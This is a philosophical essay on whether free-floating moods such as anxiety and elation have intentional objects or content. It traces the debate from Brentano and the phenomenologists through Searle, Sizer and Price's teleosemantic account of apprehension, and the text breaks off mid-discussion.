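# Moods without objects: whether free-floating anxiety and elation are about anything

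## What a mood is and what it means for a mental state to have an object

Moods are states such as anxiety, elation, gloom and irritability, which can affect everything a person does for an hour or a week without seeming to concern any one thing. They interest philosophers of mind because most other mental states plainly do concern something. A belief is a belief that something is so, and a fear is usually a fear of something. Franz Brentano claimed in 1874 that all mental states, and only mental states, have this feature. A good number of philosophers now go further, holding that it explains what conscious experience is like. Moods are among the hardest cases for both claims.

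Suppose a woman wakes up anxious. She goes over the day ahead and the people she cares about, but cannot name anything she is anxious about. Then a letter from her bank worries her, and so do the radio news and a phone call from her sister, who only wants to arrange lunch.

Her worry is directed at the letter. Philosophers call this directedness *intentionality*. Kind (2013) explains in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods* that the word comes from the Latin *intendere*, to aim, and has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. What a state is directed at is its *intentional object*. The object need not exist. Kind's example is a belief about Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once looked for but that never existed.

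The woman could take the same letter for a routine notice or for a sign of trouble, so identifying a state's object doesn't fully describe the state. It also has *content*, which is how it represents things as being. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (Crane 1998) separates these two elements of intentionality, a state's being directed on something and its presenting that thing in a certain way. On Crane's account, a pain in the ankle makes you aware of your ankle as your ankle, not as the arrangement of tendon, bone and muscle that it also is.

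The woman's state also feels a certain way to her as she lies there, tight and uneasy. Philosophers call this its *phenomenal character*. *Intentionalism* is the claim that an experience's content, meaning everything it represents, fixes its phenomenal character. *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism* (Bordini 2017) gives the example of looking at a brown desk. For an intentionalist, what this is like is nothing over and above the visual representation of a desk as brown and as having a certain shape.

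This is a stronger claim than Brentano's about all mental states. A pain might represent damage to the body and also have a feel that its content does not account for. The pain would then be intentional, but intentionalism would still be false. Crane, however, uses "intentionalism" for the weaker claim that all mental states are intentional, whatever other properties they have. To avoid confusion, Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, calls the stronger claim "representationalism", and Kind uses the same word.

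Intentionalism is attractive partly because it might help explain consciousness. If phenomenal character comes down to representation, and science can one day explain representation, then science can explain phenomenal character too. A less ambitious motive comes from introspection. In 1990 Gilbert Harman asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of the visual experience itself. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree. This is *transparency*, the claim that when we attend to an experience, we find only the things and properties it presents. Many philosophers accept some version of it for vision. But while the woman in bed can attend to her anxiety before the post arrives, it is hard to say what things or properties it presents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) includes moods among the standard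 objections to transparency, on the ground that they have little content and yet are vivid to introspection.

### Causes and objects

One might try to settle the woman's case by finding out what caused her anxiety. If she drank coffee late and slept badly, perhaps her anxiety is about that, and she doesn't know it.

Crane rejects this move, although it would have helped the side he favours. A drug may cause you to hate someone, but the object of your hatred is that person, not the drug. A man may have a lifelong fear of dogs because one frightened him as a child, but when he backs away from a different dog, it would often be wrong to say that he is afraid of the first one. People also fear future events, such as next week's operation, which cannot be causing anything today. Sometimes the cause of an emotion is also its object. But a state can have a cause without having an object, so finding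 the cause of the woman's anxiety, which presumably has one, would not tell us whether the anxiety is about anything.

In everyday English, "about" can introduce either the object of a mental state or its cause. Someone who is "grumpy about losing the match" may be angry at the loss, or the loss may have put her in a grumpy mood which, as Kind observes, is by now no more directed at the match than at anything else.

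The woman cannot say what she is anxious about, but her anxiety may still have an object. Crane says that, on any theory of intentionality, people are not always the best authorities on the contents of their own minds. He also doubts that asking "what is it about?" is a reliable test. The question sounds silly when asked of a pain in the ankle, yet Crane thinks that the pain is directed on the ankle. In *Moods*, Grzankowski and Textor discuss a similar case from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a person wakes with a general sense of dread and only later remembers a dangerous task. That dread had an object all along, and Grzankowski and Textor count it as an emotion.

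So the woman's case is a test only if she recalls nothing of the kind, and it is best to suppose that she doesn't. An opponent could still propose that her anxiety has an object she will never identify. Craig DeLancey, whom Kind cites as a rare dissenter, argues that moods may well have objects we are unaware of. That might save Brentano's thesis. It is less clear that it would help an intentionalist, who has to explain how her anxiety feels and would be appealing to something that makes no noticeable difference to how things seem to her.

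### Telling moods from emotions

Mendelovici (2013), in *Intentionalism about moods*, summarizes the usual definition. Moods tend to last, have pervasive effects, have no specific stimulus and appear not to be directed at anything, whereas emotions tend to be short, have a specific stimulus and appear to be directed at something specific.

Academics cite duration more often than any of the other marks. Beedie, Terry and Lane, in *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, asked 106 people outside academia how moods and emotions differ and compared their answers with 65 contributions to the academic literature. Of the academic authors, 62% cited duration and 41% cited intentionality. The public cited cause most often (65%) and duration less often (40%), and intentionality was not among their five most common answers. People may confuse cause and object so easily partly because they ordinarily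 tell a mood from an emotion by asking what brought it on.

Duration is a poor way to define moods, though. Kind gives counterexamples of both short moods and long emotions. An unexpected act of deep kindness can end a gloomy mood very soon after the mood begins. A strong-willed child can fume for hours, and a mild claustrophobe stuck in a lift can be terrified for a whole morning, but we would not call these emotions moods just because they last that long. Grzankowski and Textor raise a further difficulty about long moods. A low mood can last for weeks, but it is implausible that an affective experience continues while the person sleeps. Psychologists have not settled the matter either. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, reports that the American psychiatric manual of 1980 likened emotions to weather and moods to climate, while the American Psychological Association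 currently defines mood both as a short-lived emotional state and as a disposition that may last for weeks.

The stimulus test is little better. One textbook that Rust discusses defines moods as lacking an identifiable trigger, but mental health researchers spend much of their time identifying what triggers moods. Rust reports a suggestion that would reconcile the two, which is that a low mood may follow from the average of a run of bad events, none of which stands out. Even so, the test concerns the causes of moods rather than their objects. Scientists often contrast emotions with moods by saying that emotions have specific objects whereas the causes of moods are obscure, but this compares objects with causes.

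Fish (2005), in *Emotions, moods, and intentionality*, starts from the ordinary practice of asking what a person's emotion is of or about. When the answer comes readily, as when she is afraid of the loose tiger or angry with her errant child, we call her state an emotion. Yet there may be emotions without objects. Kind mentions sudden panic or anger about nothing in particular, and the bittersweet feelings that a Brahms quartet arouses, which do not seem to be about the music or anything else. Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, likewise separates a mood of apprehension from an episode of objectless fear. If she is right, lacking an object is not enough to make a state a mood.

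The remaining feature is *diffuseness*, the way a mood spreads over whatever a person encounters. Grzankowski and Textor trace the idea to the psychologist Alexander Shand, who wrote in 1914 that in a joyous mood "there is sunshine over everything". Their own example is a bad morning on which the alarm clock is annoying, then the coffee is annoyingly bitter and the shower annoyingly cold. The woman's anxiety spreads over the letter, the news and the phone call in the same way, and this pattern, more than when her anxiety ends, makes it natural to call it a mood.

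Describing moods as diffuse also leaves open whether they have objects. Many authors explain this diffuseness by saying that a mood represents something very broad. But Grzankowski and Textor point out that diffuseness alone doesn't imply this, since sunshine can light things up without being about them. Defining moods as states without objects would assume an answer to the question. Mendelovici avoids this by counting as moods those states that *appear* undirected, which leaves open whether they really are.

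### Object, content and feel

People who disagree about the woman's anxiety may disagree about whether it has an object, whether it has content, or whether its content, if it has any, determines how it feels. Much of the literature conflates these questions, though their answers can differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes the particular object of an emotion, which may be a thing (the letter) or a state of affairs (that she is overdrawn), from its formal object, the property that the emotion implicitly ascribes to the particular object. For fear, the formal object is danger. When the woman wakes, we can find no particular object for her anxiety, but danger may still play a part in it. This matters because people do tell each other that they have no reason to be so anxious, and if nothing in her anxiety concerns danger or anything like it, it is hard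 to see how the anxiety could be fitting on a bad day and misplaced on a good one.

Mendelovici uses an everyday example to suggest that a state could have content but no object. The idea of a cat can cross your mind without your thinking that anything is a cat. You have then represented something, but you have not represented any object as being any way. Whether an anxious mood could work like this is contested, but the example at least shows that "it has no object" and "it has no content" need separate arguments. *The puzzle of mood rationality* (2024) distinguishes intentionality, which is a matter of how a state strikes its subject, from representation, which is a matter for cognitive science. On this view, moods are representational but not intentional. Bordini draws a related distinction between an experience's being *of* something and its *feeling* as if it were of something, and a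 state might do one without the other.

The most common mistake in this area is to infer that moods are non-intentional from the fact that they are undirected. Kind counters it by distinguishing several claims of different strengths. Nearly everyone accepts that moods are typically not directed at anything particular. Some hold that they never are, and say that one can be in a gloomy mood but not gloomy about Mike. The claim that moods are typically non-intentional is a different one, and the claim that they are sometimes non-intentional is weaker than that. In a passage Kind quotes, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni move directly from the claim that moods have no specific targets to the claim that they seem not to be intentional. John Searle's well-known counterexample to Brentano, undirected anxiety, encourages the same inference.

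The step fails because a mental state can be about nothing in particular and still have content. Someone who believes that something, somewhere, has gone wrong has a belief about no particular thing, but the belief can still be true or false. Likewise, a mood directed at nothing in particular might be directed at everything, at the world as a whole, or at the general condition of the body. Or it might represent a property without attributing it to anything. Kind opposes intentionalism, but she thinks these possibilities make it implausible that moods are typically non-intentional. In her case against intentionalism, she grants that moods have content but denies that the content fixes how they feel.

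Some people report moods that fit none of these possibilities, because the moods seem to them to be about nothing at all, not even the world as a whole. These are *undirected moods* in the strict sense, and both Mendelovici and Bordini accept that they occur. If the woman's anxiety is one of them, telling her that she is really anxious about the world redescribes her experience without explaining it. However, her report does not settle whether the mood has content.

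A single mood with no content would refute the version of intentionalism that most of its critics attack, on which phenomenal character simply *is* content of a certain kind. On that version, there would be nothing it is like to be in a state without content, but there is something it is like to wake up anxious. On a looser version, any two experiences with the same content must feel the same, so refuting it would take two contentless moods that feel different. If one morning's anxiety and another morning's elation both have no content, they do not differ in content, and they should therefore feel alike on this version.

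An intentionalist could retreat to claiming only that content fixes the character of perception. Kind replies that the theory then no longer explains what phenomenal character in general is, which was the reason for wanting it. Fred Dretske, one of the theory's leading defenders, seems to have seen the difficulty. In 1995 he claimed that all mental facts are representational facts, "plus or minus a bit", and said he did not know what to say about some experiences, such as a general feeling of depression.

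## 1874 to 1983: does every mental state have an object?

Brentano wanted psychology to be a science in its own right, so he needed something to distinguish its subject matter from that of physics. In 1874 he proposed directedness on an object, which he found in every mental phenomenon and in no physical one. By the time the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) listed undirected anxiety, depression and elation as apparent counterexamples, so many philosophers thought his thesis was false that they rarely argued the point. Crane found this puzzling. If a moment's introspection is enough to refute Brentano, then either he had a very different inner life from everyone else or, more likely, he meant something different by intentionality.

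### What Brentano meant by an object

Brentano used "phenomenon" to mean an appearance. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, he recalls an experiment in which John Locke warmed one hand, cooled the other and put both in the same basin of water. The water felt warm to one hand and cold to the other. Brentano concluded that the warmth and cold were not in the water but were appearances, like colours and sounds. He called these physical phenomena, and he classed hearing a sound as a mental phenomenon. He believed that a real world lay behind the appearances, but thought science could study only the appearances.

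Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as an object within itself". Crane's *Brentano on intentionality* explains that he meant this literally. When you hear a sound, the sound exists in your act of hearing it. He modelled this on Aristotle's account of perception, in which an eye that sees something blue takes on the blueness without the matter. He called this "intentional inexistence", meaning existence *in* the act, but many readers have taken the term to mean that he was worried about objects that don't exist, such as Pegasus. He also drew no distinction between an act's object and its content.

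So a state can satisfy Brentano's 1874 thesis without being about anything in the outside world. If the woman who wakes up anxious feels a tightness in her chest, that felt tightness could be an object in his sense, and he would only need to say that her anxiety is directed at it. It would not count against him that she finds nothing worrying in the day ahead.

Brentano required every mental state to have an object. He divided mental phenomena into presentations, judgements, and what he called the phenomena of love and hate, which include emotion, desire and will. A presentation is having something before the mind, and the other two kinds depend on it, because you cannot love or hate without something to love or hate. He saw that bodily feelings were a difficult case. When someone is cut or burned, he admitted, it is tempting to say that there is only the pain and nothing is presented. His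 answer was that the sensation itself is the object.

The Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton had taken the opposite view, holding that in feeling, consciousness does not set anything before itself and everything is "subjectively subjective". Brentano replied that this is a contradiction, since we cannot speak of a subject where there is no object. *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach* (2012) finds this reply too quick because it relies on Hamilton's unfortunate wording. Hamilton could have said that a feeling is directed only on itself. Brentano could not consistently have called that absurd, since he thought that every mental act is directed on itself as well as on something else.

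The same paper offers a better argument for Brentano's view. If a feeling presented only itself, it would have no other content to make a pleasure differ from a pain. If it also contains and presents something more, it has an object. The paper is about bodily pleasures, but the argument would apply equally to moods, since waking elated feels nothing like waking anxious. However, the argument assumes that two feelings can differ for the person having them only in what they present, which critics of intentionalism deny.

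By 1911 Brentano had changed his mind about objects. He now said that a person who thinks of something must exist, but the thing thought of need not, so directedness only resembles a relation. Edmund Husserl, his former student, had reached a similar view ten years earlier, and it is much closer to how philosophers use the word "object" today. I suspect this shift did more to make moods look like counterexamples than any new observation about them did.

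As long as philosophers allowed the object of a mental act to be an appearance inside the act, they could always name an object for a mood. Once their standard examples of objects were letters, dogs and undiscovered planets, moods no longer seemed to have a suitable object.

### Heidegger and Sartre

The philosophers who followed Husserl, known as phenomenologists, kept the view that consciousness is always consciousness of something. Husserl had pointed out in 1901 that this object can be indefinite, as when we hear that "it" rustles or that "someone" is at the door. According to Husserl, the indefiniteness belongs to how the experience presents its object and doesn't mean that the object is missing. Grzankowski and Textor, who translate the passage, explain that someone asked what they hear may have no informative answer, yet be certain that they hear something.

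In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger made the bolder claim that anxiety makes fear possible in the first place. The claim rests on his general account of mood in the chapter *Being-in as Such*, where he argues that we are always in some mood. Even the flat state we might call having no mood is a mood, and we leave one mood only by entering another. A mood reveals our whole situation, which he calls "being-in-the-world", and is not an inner condition that then colours things. We can direct ourselves towards anything in particular only because a mood has already revealed that situation. On this account, the letter from the bank can threaten the woman only because things can already matter to her, which leaves her open to being threatened.

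This is hard to fit into Brentano's scheme, because if moods make it possible to be directed at things, a mood can hardly be one more directed state alongside beliefs and fears. But a mood that reveals a whole situation is not a blank feeling either. Heidegger says that in anxiety we are anxious in the face of being-in-the-world as such, not anything we come across in the world. According to *Being and Time*, such anxiety can arise in the most innocuous situations and does not require darkness, so the account fits the case of a woman lying in bed on an ordinary morning.

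It is less clear that Heidegger was describing her state. In *Heidegger's Anxiety*, Shockey (2016) accepts that moods reflect a general feeling of the world as helping or resisting what we do, and that this feeling shapes how we approach particular things. But he argues that Heidegger uses "anxiety" for two different moods. One is the mood a philosopher needs to see the general structure of human existence, and the other is the mood of anyone whose life is falling apart. A person in a crisis is asking how, or whether, to go on with her own life, and is poorly placed to ask what makes any life a life. If Shockey is right, we cannot assume that ordinary anxiety reveals what Heidegger says it does.

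Jean-Paul Sartre's *Sketch for a Theory of the Emotions* (1939) stays closer to everyday cases. It defines an emotion as "a transformation of the world" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *looking for the magic sartre on affect*, 2014). When every way forward seems blocked but we still have to act, the world becomes too difficult to bear. We can't change it by ordinary means, so we change how it appears to us, as if by magic.

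In Sartre's example of melancholy, someone has lost his money and would now have to find new ways of doing what he used to do, such as taking the bus instead of his car. He has neither the ability nor the will to look for them, so he comes to see the world as having an "undifferentiated structure", in which nothing stands out as worth doing. Such a world requires nothing more of him. Sartre calls this appearance of the world Bleakness. In other emotions the world appears cruel, terrible or joyful, and each emotion is "a specific manner of apprehending the world".

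Sartre thus gives melancholy a content even when the melancholy person cannot name anything he is melancholy about. Crane later used this idea in his own reply to Searle. It can stand without the rest of Sartre's theory, including the claim that we use emotions to escape from difficulties, which does not extend easily to all moods. The ruined man has a reason to want a world in which nothing is required of him, but it is hard to say what someone who simply wakes up elated would be escaping from.

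### Moods in English-language philosophy

Writers in English were more interested in how moods affect behaviour. The psychologist Shand claimed in 1914 that a mood "has to discover or to make its object". His example is a man in an ill temper who complains about his dinner. When someone shows him that the dinner is good, he complains that nobody pays him any attention, then that people have ignored his orders, then about someone disagreeable he has met. Each complaint has an object, but the ill temper came before all of them and outlasts them. Shand said that the anger in such cases is "inwardly excited" and not aroused in the ordinary way by an outside event. He thought tempers differed from moods only in being more fixed and permanent.

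Gilbert Ryle sharpened this comparison in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He wrote that words such as "irritable" are "short-term tendency words", so to call a man irritable this morning is to say what he is liable to do and feel for the next few hours. He compared a person in a mood to a rolling ship, since the whole person is nervous or gloomy just as the whole ship rolls. On this view, it makes sense to ask what a man's outburst was about, but his irritability no more needs an object than a glass's brittleness does. The Austrian philosopher Alois Höfler had already described moods as dispositions to have feelings in 1897, and Grzankowski and Textor have recently revived the idea.

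Moods as Ryle describes them would not refute what Brentano wrote in 1874. Brentano's thesis was about mental phenomena, all of which he took to be conscious, and a mere tendency to snap at people is not a conscious phenomenon. Such moods would refute only the broader thesis that most later philosophers have attributed to him, that every mental *state* has an object. A list of tendencies also does not explain why it feels like anything to lie in bed anxious before there is anyone to snap at.

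C. D. Broad argued in 1954 that moods do have an object. He held that an emotion is a cognition with an emotional tone, so that to fear a dog is to be fearfully aware of it. In a mood, the cognition is "of things in general or of one's present total environment". He added that a mood is liable to become an emotion towards the first suitable object that turns up. Shand had described the same pattern, but he thought a bad-tempered man has no object until he finds one. On Broad's account, the man already has a very large object and narrows it down.

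Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), argued that moods have more ordinary objects. We are sometimes depressed for no reason, on days when everything seems black. Kenny held that such depression still has objects, namely the things that seem black. This account respects the difference between causes and objects, and it names things that the depressed person would recognise. But it works less well for the woman's anxiety before the letter, the news and the phone call, when nothing in particular yet seems threatening to her. And if the coffee seems black in Kenny's sense because she is already depressed, we have found an object for her attitude to the coffee, but may still not have found one for the depression that produced it.

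A year later Irving Thalberg took the other side, holding that some states cannot take objects, which is a stronger claim than that they sometimes lack them. Anxiety in general can take an object, since people are anxious about exams. Thalberg's claim could therefore be true of the woman's free-floating anxiety only if it is a different kind of state from anxiety about an exam, and not the same kind that happens to lack an object this morning.

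Robert Solomon argued that moods have objects. In *The Passions* (1976) he wrote that euphoria, melancholy and depression are about the whole of our world, or indiscriminately about anything that comes our way. These are different claims, although he treated them as one. A man may be irritated by each thing he meets during the day and have no feeling about the world as a whole. Someone else may find the world as a whole bleak and still enjoy particular things in it, such as her coffee.

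The difference matters most when the woman has just woken and nothing has come along yet. If a mood is about everything in turn, her anxiety has no object at that point, and she is only ready to be anxious about whatever comes next. That is close to what Shand and Ryle thought, and it does not support Brentano. If her mood is about the world as one thing, it has an object from the start. Solomon needs this second claim to show that moods are always about something, but the familiar evidence, in which one thing after another is annoying or delightful, mostly supports the first. Kenny's "everything seems black" can be read either way, though his talk of the *things* that seem black suggests that he meant everything in turn.

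### Searle's argument

Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) opens by denying that all mental states are intentional. If I tell you that I have a belief, you can always ask what I believe, and I cannot sensibly reply that I just have a belief without believing anything. The same goes for desires. But I can intelligibly tell you that I am anxious without being anxious about anything. Searle concludes that beliefs and desires must always be about something, while nervousness and undirected anxiety "need not in that way be about anything". In his view, only some instances of anxiety, elation and depression lack an object, whereas Thalberg thought that such states exclude objects.

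Searle is right about how we talk, but a report can leave out an object that is there. "She is eating" is a complete sentence and "she is devouring" is not, yet nobody concludes that a person can eat without eating anything. Perhaps "anxious" is like "eating" and "believes" is like "devours". Searle could answer that a person who is eating can normally say what, whereas the woman has looked for an object and found none. That is a better argument, but it depends on her introspection rather than on the grammar of her report. Husserl's rustling noise shows that someone can be aware of something without being able to say what it is.

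The words "in that way" also narrow the conclusion. We specify a belief by saying *that* something is so, and anxiety of the woman's kind plainly can't be specified this way. But neither can many states that are directed on something. In an example Crane borrows from Victor Caston, someone asked to think of a number between one and ten thinks of a number, not that anything is the case. Love and hate can be directed on people without being attitudes to any particular fact about them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two pains that feel exactly alike except that one seems to be in the right hand and the other in the left, which is a difference in what they are directed on. So a mood could be intentional without being about something in the way a belief is.

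Searle's test also doesn't settle the case of someone who, asked what they are anxious about, says "everything". A follower of Solomon would take this as a true report of the mood's object, while a follower of Searle would take it to mean that the mood has none. The fact that people give this answer therefore can't decide between the two views.

Crane also argues that the states of a person anxious about an exam and a person anxious about nothing must have something in common, since both people are anxious. If undirected anxiety has no object, what the states share cannot be a kind of object, and Searle does not say in his few lines what else it might be.

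## 1985 to 2006: moods defined by what they do

Searle's test depended on what people can say about their own anxiety. Two years later Eric Lormand turned to how we use moods to explain behaviour, and over the next two decades several philosophers tried to define moods by their effects. They largely agreed on what those effects are, but some thought a state with these effects need not represent anything, while Price argued that the effects are a guide to what it represents.

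### Irritable, or angry with Bill

Price explains Lormand's argument with a story about Annie, who comes home from work in an irritable mood. Her colleague Bill telephones about work, and she snaps at him and slams the phone down. If we say she snapped because she was angry with Bill for calling her at home, we give her reason for snapping. If we say she snapped because she was irritable, we only point to something irritable people regularly do. Lormand took this difference to show that emotions are intentional and moods are not. He added the more familiar point that emotions typically have objects, whereas irritability is not about a particular thing. On his view, moods and emotions belong to different psychological categories, so a mood can't simply be a prolonged emotion. Grzankowski and Textor note that he called the position he rejected the "Duration view".

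Price rejects both arguments. A mood can lack a particular object and still have content, so the lack of an object does not support Lormand's argument. Against the argument from explanation, she imagines Annie agreeing to give Bill a pay rise because she has just noticed a large spider marching towards her. The spider is not Annie's reason for agreeing. We understand her agreement because we know how people behave when they are about to meet something alarming, and we understand why an irritable person snaps in the same way. Yet Annie's perception of the spider certainly has content.

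Lormand's appeal to objects also fails to set moods apart from emotions such as objectless panic. DeLancey's 2006 objection goes further, arguing in a passage that Kind quotes that our only evidence that moods lack objects is how they seem to us, and that a mood may have a series of objects, sometimes unrelated. He thinks the same is true of emotions. We often can't identify what an emotion is about, and an emotion can have measurable effects without our knowing that we have it. So the apparent lack of an object doesn't distinguish moods from emotions, and DeLancey treats moods as a kind of emotion.

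This is a fair warning about introspection, but it does not show that any mood has an object. Suppose Annie gets angry at the traffic, then at Bill, then at a saucepan. We could say that her irritability has had three objects, or that it has had none and has made her angry three times. DeLancey would need another reason to treat the objects of her anger as objects of her mood.

### Moods as changes in how the mind works

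Paul Griffiths proposed in 1989 that moods are higher-order functional states. A functional state is one that we identify by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes people wince and want relief. A higher-order functional state changes these patterns of cause and effect. On most evenings a call from Bill might mildly annoy Annie, but when she is irritable the same call makes her furious. On this view, her irritability is a change in how such calls affect her, rather than an extra step between the call and her anger.

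This resembles Ryle's idea that moods are tendencies. Griffiths considered the suggestion that moods are higher-order dispositions, but found several shortcomings and replaced it with the more general notion of a functional state. He also thought the layers in his description correspond to something in the physical states underlying moods and emotions. That would make his theory more realistic than one that predicts the same behaviour without layers.

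Griffiths's 1997 book gives another reason not to model moods on emotions. According to *Griffiths Elimination and Psychopathology*, he argues that our everyday concept of emotion covers three different kinds of thing: affect programs (quick, automatic patterns of response), higher cognitive states, and social constructions. If no single theory is likely to fit all three, we have little reason to expect a theory of emotion to extend to moods.

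Sizer (2000), in *Towards a computational theory of mood*, agrees that moods need their own kind of explanation. She identifies them with processes of the mind's *functional architecture*, the basic operations that store information, retrieve it and direct attention. On her account, beliefs, desires and perceptions are what these operations work on, while a mood is a bias in the operations themselves. She writes in her dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), that moods affect "how we think, not what in particular we think about". That would explain why moods seem to lack objects, since they would not be representations.

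The evidence for this comes from psychology. Sizer, in *What Feelings Can't Do*, cites studies in which people in good moods recalled pleasant memories faster and more readily than unpleasant ones, and people in bad moods did the reverse. People in good moods also take in a wider range of information, categorize things faster, and rely more on rules of thumb and past experience. In bad moods, people attend to fewer things but in more detail, and their judgements are more cautious and stay closer to the evidence in front of them. Anxious people are more vigilant, that is, generally ready to detect and respond to changes around them, and their attention goes to whatever is new or threatening. The psychologists Andrew Mathews and Colin MacLeod suggested in 1986 that this bias in attention arises before conscious attention, in the mechanisms that select what is processed further.

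Sizer stresses how general these effects are. A low mood makes unhappy memories easier to recall whatever their subject. When you deliberately try to remember unhappy occasions, by contrast, one disastrous birthday party is likely to remind you of another, because your memories are linked by subject. If the mood were a thought about something, we might expect it to bring up related thoughts in the same way.

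Sizer also argues that moods are *cognitively impenetrable*, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn for processes that do not change in direct response to what a person believes or wants. For example, you cannot just decide to pay more attention to threats in general, and it is useless to tell someone to snap out of a bad mood. However, these examples mainly show that we can't control our moods at will. Kos (2024), in *Can Non Intentional Moods Be Rational*, describes a student, Martin, who leaves an exam dejected, then compares answers with one of the best students in the class, realises that he did well and cheers up. Kos thinks that Sizer's approach can allow for this, because Martin's new belief redirects his attention without becoming the object of his mood. But if good evidence of good news reliably improves people's moods, then moods respond to beliefs more sensibly than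 the word "impenetrable" suggests.

*The influence of sad mood on cognition* (2007) reports that direct evidence of how sadness affects thinking is surprisingly limited, with robust findings only for memory of emotional material. This supports Sizer's claims about memory better than her claims about styles of thought. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023) connects the memory effect with the negative memory patterns that contribute to depression.

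How mood affects thinking seems to depend partly on the person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognition Colored by Emotion* describes an experiment in which most people thought more in stereotypes when in a good mood and less when in a bad one. People with strongly egalitarian habits of mind instead became more egalitarian when happy and more likely to show bias when sad. A good mood may therefore encourage whichever way of thinking comes most easily to someone. This is still a change in how people think, as Sizer's theory requires, but it does not fit the fixed pairing of good moods with quick thinking and bad moods with careful thinking.

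A more basic worry is that anxiety could not direct attention to threatening things unless something in the mind distinguished them from harmless ones. Sadness likewise could not favour unhappy memories unless something identified them as unhappy. So these biases are sensitive to content. Sizer can reply that a bias may be sensitive to content without having any content itself. Turning up the sensitivity dial on a smoke alarm makes the alarm respond to thinner smoke, but the dial's new position doesn't indicate that there is smoke in the room.

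### Moods and how they feel

If moods are biases of this kind, they are not feelings. Sizer compares them to heart attacks, which usually involve a feeling but are not feelings themselves, unlike itches, which are. Suppose a friend tells you that you have been irritable all day. You deny it crossly, then remember that you have snapped at everyone and broken several pencils. You work out your mood from how you have been thinking and behaving. Sizer doubts that you could find a sensation that belongs only to irritability, since anxiety feels much the same. She adds that some effects of moods occur automatically and below the level of awareness, so feelings can't be producing them. The role of feelings is to give us information, mainly about the state of our bodies, so that we can act on it.

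This makes Sizer's theory less damaging to intentionalism than it first appears. Intentionalism is about phenomenal character, and an unfelt bias has none, so a bias that lacks content is not a counterexample. The woman who wakes up anxious also has an uneasy feeling, and Sizer allows that feelings can represent bodily states.

She does raise a difficulty about the rest of the woman's experience. She says that moods colour experience as much by what they keep out as by what they let in, and that it is not clear how a purely representational account could capture this. An intentionalist can reply that if anxiety stops you from noticing the reassuring parts of a letter, your experience represents less than it otherwise would, so its content has changed. The difficulty would remain only if two experiences could feel different while representing and omitting exactly the same things.

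### Moods as states of vigilance

Sizer also mentions a suggestion that moods serve a purpose, since narrowing their attention and concentrating on problems may help people who face more demands than they have the resources to meet. Muk Wong later built on this. McGuire's *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy* describes Wong's view of mood as a mechanism that compares our mental and physical energy with the demands of our surroundings and biases our thinking accordingly.

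Kos reports an objection from Anthony Hatzimoysis. If nothing in the world seems worth pursuing, the world demands nothing of us, so on Wong's theory we should be in a very good mood, but we would probably be depressed. Kos replies that a world with nothing inviting in it is itself demanding, because it takes a lot of effort to keep going there. This reply saves the theory only by broadening "demand" to cover almost anything that might lower someone's mood.

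Wong's version also brings back the question of whether moods represent anything. We normally take a fuel gauge to represent how much fuel is in the tank, and a mood that monitors energy might represent energy in the same way. In 2006, Price had already argued from the function of moods to what they represent, although she thought this was something other than energy.

Her argument relies on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what its function requires. On her adaptation of Ruth Millikan's version, a state is intentional if the mechanism that produces it has the function of ensuring a certain response whenever some condition C holds, and if the state normally carries the information that C holds. Pain qualifies because the mechanisms that produce it function to make injured people protect themselves, and because pain normally carries the information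 that the person is injured. The much simpler visual signal that makes us blink also qualifies.

These conditions are easier to meet than they sound. A mechanism's function depends on what earlier mechanisms of its kind did that helps explain why the kind has persisted. "Normally" refers to the cases that belong to this explanation, and these cases may be rare. The requirement to carry information is also easy to meet. A state S carries the information that C when C obtains and P(C | S) > P(C), which means that C is more probable given S than it would otherwise be.

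Price asks whether moods have sometimes helped people deal with a certain kind of situation, and whether on some of those occasions they carried the information that the situation had arisen. She considers only irritability and apprehension, which she compares with anger and fear. Apprehensive people become afraid more easily, tend to notice and remember alarming things, and show milder versions of the bodily changes of fear. But unlike fear, which makes people want to do something about a threat, apprehension does not seem to make them want to do anything in particular. If apprehension were fear of everything, as Solomon's view suggests, we might expect apprehensive people to feel at least a weak desire to run away from everything, or to cower.

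Price suggests that apprehension is a state of vigilance. The function of fear is to deal with a threat that has arisen, whereas apprehension prepares a person for surroundings in which a threat is more likely than usual. Irritability similarly prepares a person for offences, making them less likely to miss a jibe and more likely to react strongly enough to prevent another.

Moods of this kind can also carry the required information. Annie might be irritable after a series of frustrations, or because she expects her difficult father to call, and in either case someone may well be about to offend her. Price concludes that the state that triggers an apprehensive mood represents a threatening situation as more likely than usual to arise soon. If coffee is the only cause, that content may be false, but the state still has it. Christine Tappolet later developed a related view of moods as perceptions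 of what is likely.

Kos, in *‘Fearish’ Moods*, objects that fearful moods would make people bad at vigilance, since they narrow attention to the most dangerous threat and leave people exposed to others. But the findings Sizer cites on narrowed attention concern negative moods in general. For anxiety, she reports a broad readiness to respond, which is close to what Price describes. Price's account also requires only that apprehension helped often enough in the past to matter.

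Kos's other objection is more serious. Someone having an unproductive day may want to stop wasting it before knowing what to do instead. Similarly, an apprehensive person may want to get away without having anywhere to go. If so, apprehension does motivate people, and it is more like fear than Price believes.

### Apprehension and objectless fear

This matters because Price relies on motivation to distinguish moods from emotions without objects. Her example is Dannie, who wakes in the night in a panic and says the next day that she was not afraid of anything in particular. The philosopher Peter Goldie, like Solomon, thinks that moods have more general objects than emotions. He distinguishes fear on waking, which is of something like the dark or the shape of the curtains, from the anxiety that may follow it in the morning, which is about everything and nothing. But Dannie's fear was as unspecific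 as any mood, so its generality cannot distinguish it from a mood.

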